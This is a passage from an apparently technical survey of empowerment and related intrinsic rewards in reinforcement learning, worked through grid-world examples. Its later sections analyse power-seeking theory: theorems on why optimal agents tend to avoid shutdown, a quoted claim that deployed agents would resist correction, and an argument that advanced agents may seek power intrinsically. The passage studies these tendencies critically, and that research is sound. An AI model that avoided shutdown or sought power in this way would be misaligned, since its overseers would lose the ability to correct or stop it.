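Because the reward persists, it can permanently change what an agent does. Suppose a task gives the robot a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the corner of the large room, and the robot also receives β times its two-step empowerment. The total reward per step is then 1 + 2.58β in the corner and 3.70β in an open cell. Ignoring travel time, the open cell gives more reward when β exceeds 1/(3.70 − 2.58), or about 0.9. Above that weight, the robot stays in the open permanently, even though it has learned where the task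 reward is.

Travel time changes the threshold slightly. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in the nearest fully open cell is four moves from the corner and would have to wait for the task reward, so it stays there at any weight above about 0.81. A robot that starts in the corner leaves only if the weight is above about 0.99, because it would lose the task reward at once and reach the open cell later. Between these two weights, each robot stays where it started.

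A count bonus has no such lasting effect. Even with a weight of 5, the bonus for an open cell falls to 1 on the 25th visit, and after that the corner's reward is always larger. With empowerment, the robot will ignore the corner as long as the weight stays the same. Salge and colleagues call this a clear reason not to use empowerment for some tasks, because an agent that maximises it will not seek out a goal state where empowerment is low.

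If the task reward were in the open part of the room instead, both rewards would lead the robot to the same area and the persistence would do no harm. It would also do little harm with the task reward in the corner if the weight were below about 0.8, since the robot would go to the corner from anywhere nearby. These thresholds depend on the horizon and the size of the task reward.

### How far ahead to look

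The table gives the figures for the same room at several horizons, assuming the room is large enough that the far walls stay out of reach. The last column ignores travel, as in the first calculation above.

| Horizon, steps | Action sequences | Open cell | Corner | Weight above which the open cell pays more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 1.36 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 0.90 |
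| 5 | 3,125 | 61 cells, 5.93 bits | 21 cells, 4.39 bits | 0.65 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 cells, 7.79 bits | 66 cells, 6.04 bits | 0.57 |

A longer horizon makes the corner worse by comparison, so a smaller weight is enough to keep the robot away from it. If a designer extends the horizon without lowering the weight, a robot that used to do its task could stop doing it.

Klyubin and colleagues note that empowerment in a uniform grid grows only logarithmically with the horizon. But it jumps when the horizon becomes long enough for the agent to reach something it can use, such as a movable box. Anything beyond the horizon has no effect on empowerment, so with a one-step horizon, a robot in the middle of a locked three-by-three cell is as empowered as one in an open field.

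The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, which soon makes exact calculation impractical when there is noise. A very long horizon can also make empowerment the same everywhere. Salge and colleagues consider 100-step empowerment in a maze of 100 cells. The agent can reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment is always log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. The reward has not faded, but it favours no cell, as on the nine-cell floor with joined edges. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings too powerful to find any structure in the world. An agent that could sense every action it had ever taken would have the same problem, because each sequence of actions would count as a different outcome.

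*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed horizon with a random one. After each step, the measurement continues with probability γ; otherwise it stops, and the current state counts as the outcome. The average horizon is one step when γ is 0.5 and 19 steps when γ is 0.95. In a grid divided by a wall with a narrow door, some of the highest empowerment values were in the middle of each half when γ was 0.5. When γ was 0.95, empowerment peaked at the door, because the agent can quickly reach either side from there, and the peak moved when the door did.

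### Plans fixed in advance and plans that react

The action sequences above are *open-loop*, meaning the agent chooses the whole sequence beforehand and carries it out without adjusting it. In a *closed-loop* version, later actions can depend on what the agent observes along the way. In a deterministic room, the robot can reach the same cells either way, because it can work out at the start everything it would observe.

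When chance events occur, empowerment can depend heavily on whether the robot can observe them before it acts. Suppose a signal shows red or green at random and then goes out, and the robot then presses one of two buttons. On green, the left button turns a lamp on and the right one turns it off. On red, they do the reverse. At the end, the robot's sensors show only the lamp. If the robot must choose a button before it sees the signal, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whichever button it chooses, so its open-loop empowerment is 0 bits. Its closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit, because watching the signal first lets it control whether the lamp ends up on or off.

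Feedback complicates the mathematics because actions and observations influence each other. A robot that copied a randomly flashing light would show high mutual information between its actions and its observations without controlling anything. Capdepuy dealt with this by using *directed information*, which measures how much the actions so far help predict the next observation at each step, beyond what earlier observations already provide. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) treats his version as the appropriate starting point because it is more general.

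*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines closed-loop empowerment by applying directed information to the whole path of states. This value is never smaller than open-loop empowerment, because a fixed sequence of actions is one of the policies the agent may choose. Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most situations, though they cited an example by Capdepuy in which feedback raised the value. Neither definition refers to the agent's past visits, so the choice between them does not affect whether empowerment fades with familiarity.

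### Having influence and using it

A robot in the open cell has 3.70 bits of empowerment even if it never moves. This is its *potential empowerment*, a property of the state. *Effective empowerment* is the influence that a particular set of behaviours exerts from that state. It is zero for a robot that always stays put, as it was for the robot that always pressed its button. It is 3.54 bits for a robot that picks each of its two actions at random. This is slightly below the maximum because several action sequences lead back to the starting cell, so the robot ends up there more often than in any other cell.

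Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference between potential and effective empowerment with a hiker. Staying on a peak from which many trails descend keeps potential empowerment high, while going down different trails on different days exercises effective empowerment. They treat behaviours as skills, which are policies that react to the current state and that the agent selects by label. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the label and the future state, and potential empowerment is the highest value that any set of skills could achieve. The effective empowerment of a learned set of skills is therefore a lower bound on potential empowerment.

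They also prove that, in the best set of skills, every skill in use lies at the same distance from a centre, which is the average of the skills' outcomes. That distance is the state's potential empowerment. The two equal scores of 0.322 for the loose button are a small case of this. Highly empowered states are central in this sense, but they need not be in the middle of the map. In one of their grids, a key at the end of a hallway opens areas that are otherwise closed. An agent that maximised potential empowerment fetched the key and then went to the middle of the room, where it had the most distinguishable skills to choose from.

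*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses effective empowerment because it is generally easier to compute. The paper defines it for one specific policy, which avoids the search for the best one. Unlike potential empowerment, however, effective empowerment can disappear because the agent stops varying its behaviour. As an agent learns a task, it often settles on a single action in each state, and the mutual information between its actions and their outcomes then falls to zero. This can look like the reward fading with familiarity, but the agent could recover it at any time by varying its actions again, even in a world it knows perfectly.

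### Estimates that change during learning

An agent rarely knows the true outcome probabilities, so it has to approximate its empowerment using its own model of the world. Salge and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from this approximation, which usually does change as the agent learns.

Suppose the robot on the slippery floor doesn't know how often its two actions are swapped, and starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It then predicts a swap with probability 1/2, so it estimates its empowerment at 0 bits. After ten moves with one swap, the standard rule for updating this belief gives a predicted swap rate of 1/6 and an estimate of 0.35 bits. After 100 moves with ten swaps, the estimate is 0.51 bits, and it approaches 0.53 if swaps continue at the same rate, so the reward increases as the robot becomes familiar with the floor.

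The estimate can fall with a cruder method. If the robot treats observed frequencies as the true probabilities and has tried each action once, with different results, it will conclude that its control is perfect and estimate 1 bit. Salge and colleagues describe this problem for continuous measurements sorted into many narrow bins, where sparse data make each action appear to have its own outcome. As the robot collects more data, its estimate drops from 1 bit towards 0.53. This could look like fading in a graph of the first few hundred steps, but the drop stops at the true value. An estimate ends at zero only if the agent's actions have no effect, or if its model wrongly predicts that they have none.

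Knowing more about the current state can also increase an agent's control. Suppose two rooms look identical, but the effects of the left and right buttons on a lamp are swapped between them. A robot that cannot tell which room it is in has no usable control over the lamp, while one that can tell has 1 bit of control. Klyubin and colleagues prove that observing such a context never lowers empowerment.

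Empowerment can fall when the world changes, for instance if a door jams or a robot's battery runs out. Such a fall reflects a real loss of control and can happen in an environment new to the agent. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death, and argue that maximising empowerment gives an agent a natural drive to avoid dying.

### Ceilings and the reason to stay

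In a finite world, empowerment cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences or of the number of distinguishable outcomes, whichever is smaller. With five actions and a two-step horizon, the first limit is log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits. The open cell has only 3.70 bits of empowerment because many sequences end in the same place.

Once the robot reaches an open cell, it gains nothing by moving to another. Belikov observes that an agent rewarded in this way may remain in a fairly small area where it can switch between many states. But the reward still affects what the robot does. If someone carries it to the corner, it receives 1.12 bits less reward on every step there than it would in the open, so it has a reason to return. An agent whose novelty bonus had faded to zero would have no such reason.

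In a continuous world, the value depends on how much noise there is. Suppose the robot can add a push of its own choosing to the crate's usual movement, which it now knows. The mean squared size of the added movement is at most P, and the slippage has variance N. By a standard formula for channels with normally distributed noise, its empowerment is

½ log₂(1 + P/N)

With P and N both equal to 1, the empowerment is 0.5 bits, the same as the information gain from the robot's first push. By the ten-thousandth push, the information gain has fallen to 0.000072 bits, but the empowerment is still 0.5 bits.

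If the slippage variance falls to 0.01, the empowerment is 3.33 bits, and if it falls to one millionth, 9.97 bits. Empowerment grows without limit as the noise approaches zero, because an exact push could encode infinitely many digits. For any number of skills, Ji and colleagues construct a continuous world in which all the skills are distinguishable even though their outcomes lie within an arbitrarily small region. Empowerment can therefore be arbitrarily large while the choice of skill makes almost no difference to any smoothly varying task reward.

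The amount of noise that designers add to keep empowerment finite also affects the size of the reward. In the crate example, reducing the assumed variance from 1 to one millionth makes the reward about 20 times larger, as would multiplying β by 20.

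## Theory: other rewards for options, variety and skills

Empowerment is one of several rewards for having many possible futures. These rewards depend on how the world works or how the agent behaves. They have no term for past visits or for what the agent has yet to learn, so familiarity alone doesn't make them fade. They differ in whether the agent has to cause the variety it is rewarded for.

### Causal entropic forces

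In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), Wissner-Gross and Freer described a force that pushes a physical system towards states from which many different futures are possible:

F = T ∇S(X, τ)

Here S(X, τ) is the entropy of the paths the system might take from state X over the next τ units of time. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which S increases fastest, and T sets the strength of the force.

A grid version shows how this differs from empowerment. Suppose the robot in the large room picks its five actions at random for two steps. From an open cell it has 25 equally likely paths, so the path entropy is 4.64 bits. From a corner, where many moves end against a wall, the path entropy is 2.96 bits, so the force would push the robot out of the corner. The open cell's two-step empowerment is only 3.70 bits, because empowerment depends on which cells the robot can reach, not on how many paths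 lead to them.

If the floor instead throws the robot to one of those five cells at random, whatever action it chooses, the path entropy is still 4.64 bits but the empowerment is zero. An agent under a causal entropic force therefore needn't be the cause of the variety.

The two ideas are still related. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) cites a proof by Tiomkin and colleagues that a generalised form of empowerment matches a controlled version of causal entropic forcing if the agent acts only at the first step and the measurement continues afterwards.

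### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that the goal of behaviour is to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as possible. On this view, an agent seeks food because it needs energy to keep moving. The value of a state s is the expected sum, starting from s, of

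γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ)]

over all future steps t. The first entropy is the unpredictability of the agent's choice of action, and the second is the unpredictability of the next state once the agent has acted. The weights α and β set their relative importance. Most of the simulations used α = 1 and β = 0, which rewards only varied actions.

In these simulations an agent beside a wall cannot choose to walk into it, so a robot moving at random in the large room earns an occupancy reward of log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits per step in the open and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits in a corner. These figures equal its one-step empowerment. But a robot rewarded for empowerment would earn 2.32 bits per step while standing still in the open, whereas one rewarded for occupancy would earn nothing unless it kept varying its actions.

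However, actions can earn this reward without having any effect. With β = 0, a robot that presses one of two disconnected buttons at random earns 1 bit per press, although its empowerment is zero. With β above zero, the robot is also rewarded for noise, whereas empowerment subtracts it. On the floor that throws it about, a robot with α = β = 1 would earn 2.32 bits for its choices and another 2.32 bits for the throws.

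Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this by making one room of a simulated arena noisy, so that every action there led to a random neighbouring cell. Agents spent more time in the noisy room as β increased. They spent less time there as the discount factor increased, because a farsighted agent needs to reach food reliably. In another simulation, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. The fence was open about half the time with β = 0, but the agent left it open almost always with β = 1, because the pet's movements then counted towards the agent's reward.

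They note that a negative β would approximate empowerment, because the agent would then prefer predictable results. The match would not be exact, because the agent would still earn 1 bit for pressing the disconnected buttons at random.

The best policy under this principle has a simple form. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to 2 raised to the power

[β H(S′|s, a) + γ · (expected value of the next state)] / α

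with everything in bits. Suppose the robot stands on a landing and has two actions at every step: stay, or step off the edge, after which it has no choices left. Falling has a value of zero. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, solving for the value of the landing gives 2.60 bits, and the robot steps off with a probability of about 0.17. With γ = 0.99 the probability is about 0.03. The principle therefore gives the agent a survival instinct without a separate reward for survival, as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out, but an agent with few options and a short view will take large risks for the sake of variety.

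Small changes to the formula can remove this instinct. Some algorithms reward an agent for staying close to a default policy that picks every available action equally often. The reward is then H(A|s) − log₂(number of actions), which is at most zero in every state, including death. An agent with this reward alone moves at random, and in the simulations it soon died.

### Visiting everywhere, and telling skills apart

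State-visitation entropy, which Hazan and colleagues studied in 2019, is the entropy of the distribution of an agent's time over states, with later steps counting for less. Like a count bonus, it favours even coverage, but it is calculated for a policy and does not depend on earlier runs. On the nine-cell floor, a robot that moves at random spends one-ninth of its time in each cell in the long run. Its visitation entropy is therefore log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, the highest possible, and would be the same after a million runs. The robot would get the same score if a machine carried it to random cells, so a high score does not require the robot to control where it goes.

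Skill discovery, by contrast, rewards differences that the agent's own behaviour produces. In *Diversity Is All You Need* (DIAYN), which Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2019, the agent draws a skill label Z at random at the start of each run and follows the policy for that label. The objective is

I(Z; S) + α H(A|S, Z)

The first term is high if an observer could tell from the agent's state which skill it is using. The second rewards random actions within each skill. To estimate the first term, a neural network predicts the skill's label z from the state s, and the agent receives the reward log₂ q(z|s) − log₂ p(z), where q(z|s) is the probability the network assigns to the correct label and p(z) is the label's probability before the run.

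With four equally likely skills, the network initially gives each label a probability of about one-quarter, so the reward is about zero. If the robot learns to go to a different corner of the nine-cell floor with each skill, the network gives the correct label a probability of one, and the reward rises to 2 bits, the maximum for four skills. It stays there as long as the robot remains in the corners. Because the reward can't rise further, the robot then has no reason to learn to reach the other five cells.

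*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) measures the information between a skill and the state in which it ends, given the starting state. The agent also learns how often to use each skill, so the objective comes closer to a channel capacity.

| Reward | What counts | Amount in a fully known world | Must the agent cause the variety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal entropic force | Entropy of future paths | 4.64 bits over two steps in an open cell | No |
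| Maximum occupancy, β = 0 | Entropy of action choices | 2.32 bits per step in an open cell | It must vary its actions, but they can have no effect |
| Maximum occupancy, β = 1 | The same, plus randomness of the next state | 2.32 bits per step, plus the entropy of any noise | No, as noise also counts |
| State-visitation entropy | Entropy of time spent in each state | Up to 3.17 bits on nine cells | No |
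| DIAYN | Information between skill and state, plus action entropy | Up to 2 bits for four skills, plus action entropy | Yes for the skills; no effect needed for action entropy |
| Variational Intrinsic Control | Information between skill and final state | Up to 2 bits for four equally likely skills | Yes |
| Empowerment | Capacity from actions to later states | 3.70 bits over two steps in an open cell | It must be able to, but needn't do so |

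### Two agents in a four-room arena

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared occupancy and empowerment in an arena of four rooms. Each room was five by five cells, with narrow openings between rooms and food in the far corner of each. The agents had up to nine actions, including diagonal moves and staying still. They lost one unit of energy per step, could store up to 100 units, and died at zero. Both agents had an exact model of the arena, so nothing in it was new to them.

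The occupancy agent, with β = 0 and a discount factor of 0.99, built up its energy and then travelled through all four rooms. It visited every location unless the food supplied very little energy. When its own energy was low, it went to the food with almost no variation in its route. By contrast, an agent rewarded for survival spent most of its time near one food source, even though 45% of its actions were random.

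The empowerment agent used a five-step horizon. It went to the middle of its room, where it could reach many different cells, returned to the food when its energy ran low, and kept alternating between the two places for the rest of the run. This is consistent with the earlier calculation for the large room, in which a robot in an open cell gains nothing by moving to another open cell.

They found a similar difference with a cart that balances a pole. The occupancy agent swung the pole through a wide range of angles, while the empowerment agent kept it close to upright. The only randomness in the empowerment agent's behaviour came from errors in estimating empowerment, so better estimates made its behaviour more predictable.

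Some of the difference came from how the agents chose their actions. The occupancy agent planned for all its discounted future reward. The empowerment agent moved to whichever neighboring state had the highest empowerment, so it would not cross a low-empowerment area to reach a better one. An empowerment agent that planned further ahead might have settled elsewhere, perhaps at a doorway. It would still have had no reason to keep moving once there, except to get food, because empowerment rewards an agent for having options, whether or not it uses them.

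### Kiefer's common formula

Kiefer argues that empowerment and maximum occupancy are both forms of constrained entropy maximisation. The agent seeks as much variety as it can, subject to some condition. For empowerment, with A for actions and O for later observations, both parts are visible in the formula:

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O|A) = H(A) − H(A|O)

The first version restates the earlier definition, in which H(O) measures the variety and H(O|A) must be low. The second rewards the agent for varied actions that an observer could infer from their results.

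The choice of variables matters a great deal. Belikov considers a reward for the information between an action and the *current* state. An agent that always turns left in one room and right in another would score highly, although its exercised influence, I(A; S′|s), is zero because the room determines its action.

Kiefer includes a third theory, *active inference*, in which an agent acts to make its observations fit an internal model. The model can contain preferred observations, such as a healthy body temperature. The agent also values observations from which it can learn about hidden states. Kiefer treats the fit with the model as the constraint on entropy.

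Kiefer argues that the maximum occupancy principle, which appears to have no constraint, has a hidden one, because its simulations treat death as a state with no further variety. Physically, a dead agent breaks up into its surroundings, which raises entropy. An agent that seeks entropy of every kind should therefore be drawn to death, unless something marks off the agent from its environment.

Suppose the robot in the landing example breaks into parts that shift at random among eight arrangements at every step. With α = β = 1, the wreck would earn 3 bits per step, while the intact robot could earn at most 1 bit per step from its two choices, so the robot should jump at once. With β = 0, the wreck earns nothing because it has no actions. Kiefer's objection therefore applies mainly to the claim that entropy alone explains survival. It hardly affects the simulations with β = 0, although the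 designer still has to decide what counts as the agent and which events count as its actions.

Kiefer and Ramírez-Ruiz et al. also disagree about whether empowerment produces varied behaviour. Kiefer points to the term H(A), which rewards varied actions, while the empowerment agent in the arena behaved almost deterministically. Both can be right, because the agent doesn't choose its actions using the probabilities that achieve the channel capacity.

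Rewards that share the common formula can differ in whether they fade, depending on which entropy the agent maximises or reduces. Uncertainty about how the world works shrinks with experience, but the variety of possible actions and outcomes doesn't have to. Active inference can combine these two quantities. In a deterministic arena that an agent knows and observes fully, it learns nothing new from its observations, so only its preferences guide its behaviour. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that even a slight preference for the food location made their active-inference agent stay there.

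### An answer or a responsive display

The agents in the four-room arena had nothing to learn. In the alarm environment of Viteri and colleagues, described earlier, an agent must choose between knowledge and control. It can inspect, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or play, which keeps the display responsive.

In play mode, each display reading consists of a digit and a colour. The agent's choice of button sets the digit, and a fair coin determines the colour. If the agent chose the two digits equally often, the reading would have 2 bits of entropy. Someone who knew which button the agent pressed would still have 1 bit of uncertainty about the colour, so the agent's empowerment is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

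Averaged over display and alarm steps, this comes to half a bit per step in play mode, against nothing in inspection mode. An agent that inspects with probability s therefore has an average reward of

(1 − s) · ½ + s · 0 = (1 − s)/2 bits

This is 0.5 bits if the agent never inspects, 0.25 if it inspects half the time and zero if it always does. The answer about the alarm adds nothing to the reward, so the best choice is s = 0. Viteri and colleagues prove that this holds for every fixed horizon and every discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and a one-step horizon, for example, play is worth 4.74 bits more than inspection. They average the reward because its undiscounted total is infinite for any agent with some chance of playing, even one that inspects 99% of the time.

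Viteri and colleagues compare exploration by asking whether one agent's records could substitute for another's. An agent that inspected can simulate what the display would have shown, because it knows the rule and can toss its own coin for the colours. An agent that played cannot as reliably reconstruct the answer it would have got by inspecting, because the alarm might still ring however long it has been silent. In the worst case, its guess is wrong at least half the time. For an agent that inspects with probability s, the smallest worst-case error is (1 − s)/2, which is also the formula for its average reward.

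This is a strict standard. Viteri and colleagues' example assigns a probability of one-half to the alarm never ringing, and halves the probability of a ring with each further step of delay. After ten silent alarm steps, an agent in play mode would put the chance of a later ring at about 0.1%, so it loses very little on average by skipping inspection. But its empowerment would be the same if inspection revealed some other fact that it could never discover in play mode, and it would then never learn that fact.

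The count bonus fails in this environment for a different reason. Inspection leaves the display dark, so nearly every observation carries the same label and that label's count rises quickly. An agent in play mode that keeps pressing one button divides its observations among three labels. Over 10,000 steps, its bonuses add up to about 337, compared with about 200 for an agent that inspected. Both agents' bonuses shrink, but more quickly after inspection, so an agent that maximises its total over those steps will skip inspection.

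A reward for surprise, defined as −log₂ of an observation's predicted probability, does no better. Both modes have an expected surprise of 2 bits at startup, although only inspection provides an answer. After that, the random colours in play mode add 1 bit at every display step, while the dark display adds none. Viteri and colleagues show that an agent maximising discounted surprise never inspects.

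Information gain, which does fade, leads the agent to inspect if it discounts future gains at all or has any finite deadline. The answer provides 1 bit at startup, while the first reading in play mode provides none. Watching the alarm forever would eventually bring the expected total to 2 bits in either mode, so an agent that valued all future gains equally would have no preference.

The other rewards for variety can also lead an agent to pass up information. Viteri and colleagues tested them in small worlds where one action reveals a hidden bit and the alternatives do not:

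- For maximum occupancy with α = β = 1, the alternative action leads to one of two states at random. That 1 bit of noise doubles the action's weight in the policy formula, so the agent reads the hidden bit only one time in three.
- For state-visitation entropy, the alternative is also a random move, and the agent then stays where it lands. With γ = 0.9, a random move scores 1.37 bits and the informative one 0.47, so the agent never reads the bit.
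- For DIAYN with two skills, each skill can earn the maximum by going to its own labelled state. The agent reads the bit at most half the time, and never reading it earns just as much.

A lasting reward therefore doesn't necessarily produce lasting exploration. The display in play mode stays controllable forever, and an agent rewarded for control gains no reward by giving up that control to get an answer. The occupancy agent did keep moving through all four rooms, but it already knew what was in them.

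A reward that fades doesn't guarantee good exploration either. Viteri and colleagues describe a choice between learning four hidden bits at once and learning only three of them, one at a time. One reward for changes in belief adds up the squared changes in the square roots of the agent's probabilities. Under this reward, learning all four bits at once earns 1.5, while learning three separately earns 0.59 each, for a total of 1.76. An agent that maximises this reward without discounting therefore learns three bits and never learns the fourth, whereas an agent rewarded for information gain learns all four.

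## Theory: how closely empowerment matches power-seeking

The empowerment agent in the alarm environment permanently gives up an answer to keep control of a display. AI safety researchers worry about agents that would hold on to more important things in the same way, such as money, computers or their own off switch. *Power-seeking* means choosing actions because they keep or widen the agent's ability to bring about many different outcomes. By that definition, an agent that maximises empowerment seeks power by design. Most of the safety literature, however, concerns agents that seek power as a means to another goal.

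### Power as a means and power as a reward

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain intermediate goals, such as survival and resources, because these help with so many final goals. This is the *instrumental convergence* thesis. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) repeats Marvin Minsky's example of a machine that turns the planet into computing hardware solely to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture.

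Turner and colleagues also quote Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, who argued that artificial intelligence never had to evolve and so lacks the survival instinct that leads to domination. They reply that no instinct is necessary, because the structure of an environment can make power useful for most goals. A reward for empowerment would supply something close to the instinct that LeCun and Zador say is missing.

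The two motives lead to different behaviour when the agent must give up options to do its task. Suppose the robot stands in a hall where it can wait or go through one of four doors, each leading to a room it can never leave. Its task reward is 0.8 per step in the best room and 0.3 in the hall. A robot rewarded only for the task enters the best room at once, and its one-step empowerment drops from log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, to zero. A robot rewarded only for empowerment waits in the hall forever. If the robot receives both rewards, with weight β on empowerment, it waits when 0.3 + 2.32β is more than 0.8, which means β is above about 0.22.

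An agent that seeks power as a means to a goal will therefore give up power when the goal requires it, while an agent rewarded for influence may never do so.

### Turner and colleagues' POWER

Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an agent starting there could do at a goal picked at random. They write the measure in capitals, as POWER, to separate it from the everyday word:

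POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

The goal R assigns a reward to every state. V\*(s) is the highest discounted return the agent could get from state s under that goal. The average is over a distribution of goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and can't change that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1 and puts it on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

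The motivation for the measure is an agent that receives a new task at regular intervals and has free time in between. If it doesn't know the next task, it should spend its free time going to the state with the highest average optimal value. For example, a delivery robot waiting for an order might park at a crossroads.

Like empowerment, POWER has no term for past visits, so it doesn't fade as the environment becomes familiar. But it assumes that the agent can find the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would make you pick the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say you have the power to win. They therefore define a second version based on the policies the agent knows how to find, which rises as the environment becomes familiar. Their example is an environment with five permanent outcomes, two of them very hard to discover. If each outcome's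 value is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the agent's POWER is 0.5 when it knows nothing, 0.75 once it has found the three easy outcomes, and 0.83 once it knows all five.

### What the theorems prove

The theorems are proved by shuffling the values that a goal assigns to different states. Suppose a robot can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and its goal gives each state a different value. There are 24 ways to assign those values to the states, and shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them. A robot that maximises its long-run average reward therefore avoids shutdown in the other 18.

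Turner and colleagues generalise this in several steps. Proposition 6.6 compares two states, where everything the agent could do from the second has a counterpart among the things it could do from the first. For any goal, at least as many shuffles give the first state more POWER as give it less. Proposition 6.9 extends the result to actions. At every discount factor, keeping more options open tends to be optimal and tends to lead to more POWER, but only at forks where the agent can't reach the states on either branch by some other way. Theorem 6.13 shows that agents that maximise average reward tend to end up in the part of the environment with more ways to settle down. Since shutdown is usually a single permanent state, such agents tend to avoid it.

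In the toy environment that Turner and colleagues use, at least half of all shuffles favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raise this to at least three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. The example above gives the same fraction, and like the toy environment, it has four states in which an agent can stay forever. Turner and Tadepalli add that in *Pac-Man*, where a living player can reach thousands of configurations, perhaps only one goal in a million would make it best to die immediately.

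These results assume a finite environment that the agent observes fully, enough symmetry for the shuffles to work, and an agent that behaves optimally. They also give every shuffle equal weight, although designers don't choose goals by shuffling. Turner and Tadepalli relax the assumption of optimality and show similar tendencies for many other ways of making decisions, including some that learn from experience. Their result holds as long as changing a parameter such as the goal can redirect the agent towards different outcomes.

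In his thesis, Turner (2022) takes the theorems to suggest that a deployed agent would very probably resist correction, "since most agent goals conflict with ours". The quoted clause adds a premise about real goals that the theorems don't establish. The earlier paper is more careful, stating that its results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

In some environments, most goals favor the option with less power. In one of Turner and colleagues' counterexamples, an agent can go north to a state that offers three permanent outcomes, or northeast to a state that offers only two of them. Going north leads to more POWER (0.75 against 0.67), but going northeast is optimal for two-thirds of goals, because going north is a detour unless the third outcome is the best one. An agent rewarded for empowerment, with a horizon long enough to reach all three outcomes, would always go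 north, because that state offers 1.58 bits of empowerment and the other offers only 1.

### One state, two measures

The measures can be compared directly in a state from which an agent can reach any of k permanent outcomes in one step. The value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. If the best outcome has value m, the agent collects γm + γ²m + …, which equals γm/(1 − γ). The factor in the definition of POWER cancels everything except m, so POWER is the average of the highest of k random numbers, which is k/(k + 1) for any discount factor. Empowerment is log₂ k, because the agent can reliably produce k different results.

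| Permanent outcomes, k | POWER | POWER gained by doubling k | Empowerment, bits | Empowerment gained by doubling k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.133 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.089 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.029 | 4 | 1 |

Both measures rise with k. An agent that gains an option and loses none can still do whatever it did before, so neither its best result nor its capacity can fall. Noise lowers both measures. If k = 2 and the floor swaps the two outcomes 10% of the time, the agent gets the better outcome 90% of the time and the worse one otherwise. Its POWER falls from 0.667 to 0.9 × 0.667 + 0.1 × 0.333 = 0.633, and its empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53, as on the slippery floor.

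POWER drops much less because it depends on how much value the agent loses in a swap, and the worse of two random outcomes is still worth a third on average. Empowerment measures how well the outcome identifies the choice, and even occasional swaps make the outcome much less informative. The gap grows with the noise. If the floor swaps the outcomes 40% of the time, the agent keeps 20% of its noise-free advantage in POWER, measured from the minimum of 0.5, while its empowerment falls to 0.03 bits, or 3% of the noise-free value.

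POWER and empowerment can even rank two places differently. Suppose one hall has three doors that always work. Another has four, but one time in ten the robot ends up behind a random door other than the one it chose. The four-door hall has slightly more POWER (0.76 against 0.75) but less empowerment (1.37 bits against 1.58). A robot waiting for a random task should therefore prefer the four-door hall, while a robot rewarded for empowerment should prefer the three-door hall.

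The difference in size matters more when there are many options. Going from a million outcomes to two million adds about 0.0000005 to POWER but one bit to empowerment. An agent that wants power for a goal of this kind soon has nearly all it can use, while an agent rewarded for empowerment gains as much from the twentieth doubling of its outcomes as from the first, provided the new outcomes lie within its horizon.

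However, this contrast depends on goal values having an upper limit, as they do in Turner and colleagues' definition. If the values instead followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, where very high values are rare but possible, the average best of k values would be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. For large k, each doubling of k adds nearly 0.7 to this sum, so it grows logarithmically, as empowerment does. An agent whose goal has no upper limit on value can therefore have as strong an incentive to gain options as an agent rewarded for having them.

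Turner and colleagues object that empowerment needs an arbitrary horizon, whereas POWER uses the agent's discount factor. Suppose a robot must walk down a five-step corridor before it can choose among four permanent outcomes. With γ = 0.9, the delay lowers its POWER at the start of the corridor from 0.8 to 0.68. Its empowerment there is zero for a horizon of five steps and 2 bits for a horizon of six.

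In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even, so it never converges as the horizon grows. In another, two states have equal empowerment although one lets the agent choose its intermediate and final states independently. Measuring only the final state misses that freedom. They concede that measuring capacity over the whole path might fix this, as the closed-loop definition described earlier does.

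### An intrinsic route to power

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an advanced agent could seek power even when power doesn't help with its task. Their argument is about AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI cannot be computed. A variant called Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. It makes these predictions with ζ, a weighted mixture of candidate policies.

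Hayashi and Takahashi give Self-AIXI a penalty for the divergence between the best policy π\* and the mixture ζ. A divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they match. They then derive the relation

variational empowerment = empowerment − divergence

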